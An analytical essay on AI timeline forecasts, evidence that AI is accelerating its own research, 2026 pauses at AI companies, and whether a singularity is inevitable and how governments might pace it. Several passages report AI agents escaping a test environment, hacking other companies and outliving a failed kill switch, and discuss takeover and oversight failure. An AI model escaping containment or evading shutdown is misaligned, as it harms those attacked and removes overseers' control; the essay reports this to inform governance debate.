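The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is unusual in regularly grading and revising its own work. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this figure to about 75 percent. Revenue, however, exceeded the scenario's forecast. Todd notes that the scenario put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at 38 billion dollars by September 2026, when Anthropic's was about 65 billion.

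The group's dates moved several times during the year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes a milestone at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo had moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had moved only slightly earlier.

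The next change was much larger. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate from METR, the evaluation group, which they took to mean that one company was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speedup by November.

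The surprise is a good reason to expect earlier dates, but also a reason to trust the model less. Lifland and colleagues could not determine with confidence why it had failed. They checked their new forecast with several simpler methods, whose central dates ranged from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the methods are not independent, because most of them extend recent trends in AI research at the same few companies.

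Others also moved their forecasts earlier. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes similar changes by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. It also covers many sceptics. Much of this movement was a response to the same METR report, so the new dates should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence. If the METR estimate is too high, several of these forecasts would have to move later.

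### Early, probable and inevitable

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* makes its forecast for 2027 on the condition that there is "no substantial deliberate slowdown". An unconditional forecast also requires a judgement about politics. If the chance of reaching the milestone by a certain date is 90 percent without a slowdown and 10 percent with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 40 percent, then the overall chance is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10, or 58 percent. Even if better measurements of AI raised the 90 percent to 99, the overall chance would be only about 63 percent.

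How soon something will happen also doesn't determine whether anyone can prevent it. An airline can cancel a flight that leaves in an hour, but as far as anyone knows, nobody can prevent the death of the Sun billions of years from now. A short timeline strengthens the case for practical inevitability in one respect, because governments would have less time to negotiate an agreement and build the means to verify compliance. But it may also frighten them into acting, which a distant danger rarely does.

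The forecasters with some of the earliest dates act as though the outcome is still open. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Christiano has also called for a pause. If companies paused for two years and built the system in 2029, the forecast for 2027 would not have been wrong, because it assumed no pause. But the delay would show that people could choose the date.

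## AI development in 2025 and 2026

The forecasts for 2027 and the case for inevitability both assume that AI already speeds up its own development and that nobody will deliberately slow it down. Events in 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence about each assumption.

In June 2025 Altman said, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The mathematician Klainerman (2026) disagrees in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* He takes the event horizon to mean creating a system that can improve itself without human help, and sees no sign of one. Some programs do improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly modifies its own software for writing code and tests the changes. AlphaEvolve proposes better algorithms, including some that help train the language model it runs on. Klainerman compares these programs to chemists' attempts to create life.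 Chemists have made many of a cell's components but can't yet get them to sustain one another, and he thinks improving pieces of an AI system under human direction is just as far from a process that keeps itself going.

Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* made a weaker claim than the one Klainerman rejects. It conceded that AI was not rewriting its own code unaided, and called the use of AI tools to build better AI a "larval" form of self-improvement. Altman and Klainerman could therefore agree about what AI was doing in 2025. They differ over whether a feedback loop that still includes people counts as a takeoff. The best evidence on that question is whether the loop speeds up progress.

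### Time horizons

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the successful attempts to get a length. An AI system then tries each task six times. Its chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

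chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and b measures how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance is 50 percent. If h is two hours and b is 0.86, the system has about an 80 percent chance of completing a 24-minute task and a 20 percent chance of completing a ten-hour one.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A system's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

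From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the new doubling time at about 3.6 months. Horizons therefore grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the old rate. The best public models could handle tasks of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 they had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, which METR needed because its older set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

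The 27-hour figure is a rough estimate. METR's human testers do not know the project beforehand, so 27 hours is the time a new contractor would need, and an experienced employee might be much quicker. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true figure could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. The doubling time is much more certain, because it changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

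*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons came from this easy range. The latest models are well past it, so it cannot explain why they are improving faster.

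Training methods might explain the acceleration instead. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can score a model's attempts. A computer can also score METR's main tasks, and models did worse where success depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. This weakness matters for self-improvement because designing tests is part of AI research. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score, but a time horizon of 27 hours does not measure that ability.

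### How much research AI does

Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the research, which also involves choosing what to test and interpreting the results.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says people still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to pause.

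OpenAI released more detailed figures in November, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises:

| Research tasks at OpenAI, by time a person would need | Completed without human help, March | Completed without human help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents completed a larger share of the four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate roughly doubled or more in seven months. These figures depend on which tasks researchers chose to give the agents. The success rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers used agents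 heavily enough to run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day.

The same figures suggest that agents have an even chance of finishing a task of about two hours, compared with METR's estimate of 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison for tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time. Extrapolations from test scores gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data implied for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's did. Critics replied that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to assume that test results describe daily work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

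A model that can't replace an employee can still make employees faster. METR ran a small experiment in which people had eight hours to speed up a program for adjusting a language model. It randomly gave each participant one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports that those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this better evidence than asking staff how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) had criticised such a survey at Anthropic for its small sample and the framing of its questions. But the experiment was a pilot with a single task, and the goal of that task, a shorter running time, is unusually easy to measure.

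### Is progress speeding up?

The strongest evidence comes from inside Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues note METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. METR also saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further.

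Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, though METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

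These findings support Altman's picture of a feedback loop, but not his date for the start of the takeoff. METR's baseline period runs until October 2025, so progress was still at what METR treats as its normal pace when he said that the takeoff had started, and it accelerated only later.

Klainerman is right that people still direct the process. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes a similar test, in which AI systems materially improving their own training without human oversight would be evidence of a break with normal progress. No company has reported that. But if researchers with better AI produce still better AI sooner, progress can accelerate for years while people go on choosing the experiments. Klainerman's stronger argument is that optimising for a fixed goal cannot produce new concepts such as calculus or quantum mechanics. The failure of METR's AI-designed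 tests mildly supports this, although nobody knows whether improving AI requires ideas of that depth.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers whether the loop will run away and divides it into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more effective research produces better AI. METR's report persuaded Davidson that the first step was much stronger than he had thought. On the second step, a doubling of the pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra labour nearly useless, but the shortage may still matter later, when much more labour competes for the same chips. Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is probably nearer than he had believed, but that an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable".

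### Three interruptions

People stopped some of the most advanced AI work three times between June and October 2026.

| Dates | What stopped | Who stopped it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 1 July | Use of Anthropic's two most advanced models | US Commerce Department | 19 days |
| August (announced on the 18th) | Some of OpenAI's frontier training | OpenAI | Two weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | 11 days |

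The government had become interested in April, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. Axios says this pushed the Trump administration into the role of industry gatekeeper. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the Commerce Department then used export controls to force the June withdrawal. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Commerce Department's order stopped people from using finished models but did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones.

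In August, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts, because it was losing control of its own systems. In July, it had revealed that its agents escaped a closed testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the pause followed the escape of an unreleased model and that the company moved resources to safety.

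Less than three weeks after the pause should have ended, another model escaped. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that a research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet, and that the kill switch failed. The failed switch matters as much as the escape, because a company cannot pause a system that it cannot switch off. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) describes one of the changes that followed. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) adds that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

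There is no sign that Anthropic or Google held back to match OpenAI's September pause. Mowshowitz dates Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 to about six weeks before 9 November, which is during the pause or within a few days of it. Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026). Release dates are an imperfect guide to who was pausing, however, because a company can release in September a model it finished training in July.

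### Electricity, memory and land

AI companies also faced limits unrelated to their own caution. In its November outlook, the International Energy Agency blames slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment for holding back data centres, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026). Planned projects in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia need far more power than the local grids can supply, and some will never go ahead. Memory is scarce largely because of AI. The research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders already take about half of the available capacity, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, December 2026).

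Makrehchi proposes that AI remains within normal technological change as long as computing power, energy and data limit it. AI still meets this condition, but the limits are slowing its growth rather than ending it. The agency still expects data centres to use about twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, and the shortages and high prices give manufacturers a strong reason to build more factories.

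Voters created a different obstacle on 3 November 2026, when Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres and opponents of data centres won nearly all of them (Political Wire, November 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). The opponents were mostly worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution, not superintelligence. Vinge's reasoning about bans applies well here, because a company that loses a vote in one county can look for land in the next. Companies might run out of convenient sites if enough counties refused, but 41 measures are far too few for that.

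### Calls to slow down

Many people who build advanced AI also asked for a way to slow it. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading company to call explicitly for an internationally coordinated means of pausing. On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) stresses that the letter asked for tools to slow development if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. The letter, as quoted by SmarterX, says people should be able to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

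The letter had 1,324 signatories by early August, according to Willison (2026), including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. OpenAI also endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes the company's statement that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which commits it to nothing now. Days earlier, a different open letter had defended AI models that anyone can download. Such models make a pause harder to enforce, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

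The demand became more urgent in September. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, publicly accused OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and risking human extinction. Klainerman notes that Coxon's posts received more than 170 million views within days, and that OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the day they appeared. Amodei called for a slowdown that month. According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026), Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

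None of these companies slowed their releases much. On 6 October, five days after its pause ended, OpenAI published hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts. Meta introduced its most capable models on 12 October, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users on 28 October, and Anthropic presented Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

Game theory offers an explanation for this other than hypocrisy. Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but it could also be a trust dilemma. Companies may race in either game even though they would all prefer a joint slowdown, so the events of that autumn cannot show which game they are playing. A verified offer to stop together would be a better test, because only in a trust dilemma would each company keep to the agreement once it was sure the others would.

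### Vinge's prediction

AI progress continued in 2026, but this barely tests Vinge's prediction that even terrified governments would not stop it. The US government was worried enough to force two models off the market, and then allowed them back within three weeks. A government that feared for its country's survival would presumably have kept them off longer and also stopped the training of their successors.

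The interruptions only partly fit Vinge's argument. He expected a ban to let someone else make the advance, and OpenAI's competitors did keep working while it paused. But he gave no reason to expect a leading company to stop on its own, twice in about a month, with rivals close behind. The Commerce Department needed no new law or treaty to make one of the world's most advanced AI companies withdraw its best products.

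However, the pauses were too short to set the companies back much. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and a company pauses while an equal rival carries on, the rival's horizon will be about 7 percent longer after 11 days, three times as long after six months and ten times as long after a year. A company that accepts an 11-day pause might well refuse the longer ones. To accept a year-long pause, it would need to be confident that every serious competitor, in China as well as the United States, had also stopped. No group of developers or governments has yet kept a joint halt going for even a month.

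## What inevitability would mean for governance

If a singularity is inevitable, it may seem pointless for governments to do anything about it. Ancient philosophers called this kind of reasoning the idle argument, or lazy argument, and illustrated it with a sick man deciding whether to call a doctor. If he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls one, and if he is fated to die of the illness, he will die either way. One of the two must be his fate, so calling a doctor is pointless.

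The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate, answered by distinguishing two kinds of outcome, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*. Simple outcomes happen whatever people do, while conjoined outcomes happen through what people do. Every mortal dies eventually, with or without a doctor. But if a man is fated to recover through treatment, he is also fated to seek it, and the two events are "co-fated". Chrysippus pointed out that a man may be certain to wrestle tomorrow, but he won't wrestle without an opponent. In the same way, the patient may be certain to recover even though he would have died without the doctor.

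The idle argument fails because "it will happen" does not mean "it will happen whatever anyone does". A singularity brought about by AI would depend on what people do, since they have to design the chips, train the models and pay for the electricity. Even if its arrival could be predicted with perfect reliability, it would not follow that it would have arrived if governments had acted differently.

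The Stoics also compared people to a dog tied to a moving cart, which can trot along willingly or resist and get dragged. The destination is fixed, and the dog can affect only how it gets there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Chrysippus meant the comparison this way, because it would make effort futile. But many believers in the singularity hold a similar view, and even on that view people have good reason to care how they get there.

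### What each kind of inevitability rules out

Governments could try to prevent a singularity permanently, delay it, influence who builds the first superintelligence, impose safety conditions on the builders, or prepare society for the result. The three senses of inevitability leave different options open.

| Policy | Law-like | Conditional | Practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent prevention | Impossible | Possible only if technological development stops | Possible in principle, but nobody will do it |
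| Delay | Possible, unless the law also fixes the date | Possible | Possible, if enough builders will accept it |
| Choosing who builds it | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Safety conditions | Possible | Possible | Possible, within limits set by competition |
| Preparation | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Law-like inevitability would leave governments the fewest options. If Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns fixes his date of 2045 as well as the outcome, governments can neither prevent the singularity nor delay it. But the law does not determine which country builds the machine or how carefully its engineers test it.

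If a singularity is conditionally inevitable, people could prevent it only by ending technological development, which would also mean giving up new medicines and better crops. Few governments would consider that. People could still delay a singularity, because Bostrom's completion conjecture, the clearest version of this view, is only about what people will eventually be able to do.

Practical inevitability is a prediction about choices, so it is an odd premise for the people making them. A smoker may be right that he will light another cigarette, but that isn't a reason to light it. A government can reasonably take its rivals' behaviour as given, but not its own decision. It can also try to change which coalitions are feasible, for instance by funding the inspection methods a treaty would need.

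*On Inevitability* (2026), an essay arguing that superintelligence is not inevitable, identifies the related mistake of arguing that machines will eventually surpass humans and concluding that someone should build such machines today. The essay compares this to saying, "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?" It suggests attaching a number of years to every claim of inevitability, so that "10-inevitable" means inevitable within ten years. Someone who thinks superintelligence is 50-inevitable but not 10-inevitable admits that people might be able to delay it for decades.

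### When a delay is worth attempting

Suppose that a singularity is certain to come, and that preparation alone leaves a 10 percent risk of disaster. A government could also attempt a delay. The attempt adds 1 percentage point to the risk through friction, because it antagonises rivals and may drive some research underground. If it succeeds, engineers gain time to make the machine safer, and the risk falls by 5 points. If *p* is the chance of success, the total risk in percent is:

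risk = 10 + 1 − 5*p*

The attempt is worth making if its chance of success, *p*, exceeds 20 percent, because the risk is then below 10 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, the risk falls to 8.5 percent. If it is 10 percent, the risk rises to 10.5 percent, and the government should concentrate on preparation. The singularity happens in every case, so its inevitability doesn't affect the decision.

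A delay is worth attempting only if its chance of success exceeds the friction divided by the benefit. With a benefit of 5 points, a friction of 3 points would require a 60 percent chance, and if the friction were 6 points, no chance would be high enough. A badly designed delay can therefore be worse than no delay.

The calculation leaves out the benefits that people would have to wait for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The harm from waiting would be greatest if a superintelligence could end all death. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. A year's delay would then lead to as many deaths, on average, as a 0.75-percentage-point increase in the risk of a disaster that killed everyone. A delay that was certain to cut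 that risk by 5 percentage points would be worthwhile if it lasted no more than six to seven years. A longer delay would be justified if future generations were counted, or if the superintelligence would prevent only some deaths.

### Changing the order

Differential technological development is a natural policy for anyone who thinks every important technology will arrive eventually. Bostrom, who introduced the idea, argued that people who can't choose which technologies arrive may still be able to choose which arrive first. For example, developing a vaccine a year before an engineered virus appears, rather than a year after, may save millions of people.

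Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that as people understand the world better, they develop technologies that give them more power both to improve it and to damage it. They therefore need a way to supply enough safety to keep up with that power. He presents this as a recurring problem that also affects genetic engineering, geoengineering and brain-computer interfaces.

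The main difficulty is telling protective research from dangerous research. Training language models on human feedback began partly as safety work, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell, which brought more money into the AI race. Some protections also can't come before the dangerous system, because engineers can test them properly only on that system. The policy works best where the two kinds of research are easy to separate, as with better locks for biological laboratories.

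### Building it because someone else will

Barnett and colleagues want to hasten automation because they expect others to start it anyway. A common version of this argument is that a careful company, or a democratic country, should build superintelligence before a worse one does. Amodei does not want to go as fast as possible, but he gives a similar reason for building AI at all. He writes that if careful developers abstain, humanity either loses the benefits or leaves AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

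This argument is weaker than it looks. If someone else would build the same machine at the same time, a company that joins the race hardly changes when the machine arrives, so it can't take much credit for bringing the benefits sooner. If it does bring the date forward, the date was not fixed. The remaining justification is that the company would build a safer machine than whoever would otherwise have won. That may be true, but every company in the race can make the same claim, and each new entrant puts more pressure on the others.

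*On Inevitability* rejects the usual appeal to China. It argues that if Americans can see that a superintelligence would be catastrophic, Chinese leaders can see it too, and neither government wants to destroy its own country. The essay adds that something inevitable would not depend on so few companies, and counts only two at the frontier, both in one city. That count is too low, since Google and Meta also released very capable models in the autumn of 2026. But even five or six companies with enormous data centres are much easier to regulate than thousands of laboratories would be.

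### A speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on the choices of developers and governments, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. It proposes five principles for legislation, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

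The speed limit bears most directly on an intelligence explosion. A company would have to wait before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

A fixed wait sets a minimum time for each turn of the feedback loop. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes four months to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The table shows the total time with and without a wait after each generation.

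| Generations | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5 months | 9.3 months | 19.3 months |
| 10 | 8.0 months | 12.6 months | 37.6 months |

Without a wait, any number of generations would fit into eight months. With a 90-day wait for each generation, ten generations would take more than three years. These figures overstate the effect of the wait, because older models could keep working on the successor during it. They also assume every serious developer obeys the rule.

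Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He meant that a leading company was seeking rules that would serve its own interests. In September, he had told CBS News that the fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval, and that he told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return.

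The charge of regulatory capture is plausible. Audits and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, and a rule that slows every company equally tends to preserve the leader's position. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. But Karpf wants more regulation, as long as the industry doesn't design it, and *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) takes a similar view. A waiting period for unusually strong models would also apply first to the company that has them. A proposal can serve its author's interests and still reduce risk, so legislators need to examine each rule separately.

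Liability is a poor substitute when the possible damage is extreme. It can deter a company from releasing a model that helps criminals break into banks, because the banks can sue. It deters much less when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, and not at all when nobody would survive to sue. Advice to slow down unconditionally also does not address companies' fear that their rivals would carry on, which is a reason to ask for a law that binds everyone.

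### A pause and a treaty

Other critics think the plan does not go far enough. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States could not slow down long enough without an agreement.

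Lifland therefore wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed because China's leaders were determined to race, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. The plan does not depend on the treaty succeeding. Its weak point is that American officials who wanted to race could decide too early that China was not serious.

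Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in a passage that Lifland quotes. He does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, he values its benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His objection therefore depends partly on a judgement about safety that new evidence could change.

The research institute MIRI makes the opposite judgement. Its *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals its makers did not intend, and that this would be lethal. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like present methods, but thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert this.

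Much of the disagreement about policy comes from disagreement about the level of risk. If preparation alone left a 90 percent risk and a successful delay halved it, an attempt at delay that itself added 1 percentage point of risk would need only about a 2 percent chance of success to be worthwhile. If the attempt added 10 points, perhaps because enforcement could lead to war, it would need about a 22 percent chance. Someone who thinks careful companies can get the risk down to 2 percent would reject the attempt that adds 10 points, because it could remove at most 2.

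In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports that more than 133,000 people had signed by 2026. The prohibition would end if both conditions were met, so someone who believes that superintelligence will come eventually could still sign.

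A ban would need inspectors with access to data centres in rival countries and a plan for dealing with any country that refused to join. Signatures calling for a ban show that many people want one, but not that governments could enforce it.

### How belief in inevitability changes the outcome

Fisher and Severini think that if advanced AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. In a trust dilemma, where each side holds back only if it expects the other to, public belief that the race cannot be stopped may be enough to start it. They therefore see a practical benefit in admitting how uncertain long-range forecasts are, because doing so leaves governments and companies more room to act.

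In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), O'Sullivan gave a fuller account of how such a belief spreads, which he calls "the manufacture of inevitability". Investors fund AI because superintelligence seems near. Researchers join the companies because the future seems to be there, and governments hold back regulation so as not to handicap their national champions. Other approaches to AI lose money and talent, and the prediction comes closer to being true because it attracted those resources.

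O'Sullivan also argues that the belief gives power to a few companies. If people believe that a godlike machine is coming and that only these companies understand it, they see the companies as humanity's guardians and scrutinize their decisions about what to build less. They stop asking whether anyone should build the machine and ask only how to manage its arrival. He argues that harms AI already causes, such as the surveillance of warehouse workers, also get less attention.

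O'Sullivan's example is the failed attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire them. Altman returned and board members resigned. For O'Sullivan, this showed that talk of saving humanity stopped mattering as soon as it conflicted with investors' interests. It certainly showed how hard it was for a small board to restrain a company in which so many people had a financial stake.

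The argument explains why companies benefit from the belief but does not show that the belief is false. O'Sullivan could describe the danger as theoretical in 2025, but AI agents have since escaped from test environments and attacked other companies, so some of the warnings now describe real events. The belief can lead more people to try to build a superintelligence and fewer to try to stop them, but it cannot make a superintelligence physically possible or raise the returns to research.

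Psychologists have tested whether people like an outcome more when they expect it. Before the 2000 American presidential election, Kay, Jimenez and Jost gave nearly 300 people differing reports of how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002) reports that Democrats and Republicans found each candidate more desirable when his victory seemed more likely, even if he belonged to the other party. People with no party preference did not show this effect, so it seems to depend on caring about the result.

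*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) compared opinions shortly before and after three real changes: a restriction on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios in Ontario, and the inauguration of Donald Trump. Opinions became more favourable once each change took effect. People already knew the changes were coming, so expectation alone had not produced all the acceptance. If AI is similar, many people who oppose a system before its release may come to accept it soon afterward.

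An experiment on speed limits suggests that certainty matters too. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), found that people who read that a lower limit would definitely come into force viewed it more favorably than a comparison group did. Those who read that it would probably come into force viewed it less favorably. Telling the public that superintelligence is certain may therefore weaken opposition, while telling them it is likely may strengthen it.

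None of these experiments was about AI. Their participants had little or no influence over the outcomes, whereas company executives and ministers can affect whether a singularity happens, so the experiments are better evidence of how the public might respond to claims of inevitability than of how the people building AI would.

### Governing what people cannot understand

Preparation and safety conditions are the policies that make sense whichever kind of inevitability is meant, but they assume that people can still govern after machines surpass them. Governments control institutions that most citizens don't understand, and Rost gives central banks as an example. Most legislators couldn't set interest rates well, but they can compare inflation with the target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. If the leaders explain their decisions badly, the other two checks still work.

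Rost argues that such arrangements depend on "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. He imagines a superintelligence that has a limited official role, such as monitoring a treaty, and is trying to do its job. Even then, the usual checks might fail together, because each requires people to judge how well the machine is performing. For example, three checks that each miss a serious abuse 20 percent of the time would all miss it only 0.8 percent of the time if they failed independently, but 20 percent of the time if they failed for the same reason.

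Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw it. COMPAS, a program American courts have used to estimate whether offenders will commit further crimes, is an example of the first kind. Its developer kept the method secret, but a statistician could have understood it. Better tools and disclosure laws can help with such secrecy, but not with reasoning that no human could follow.

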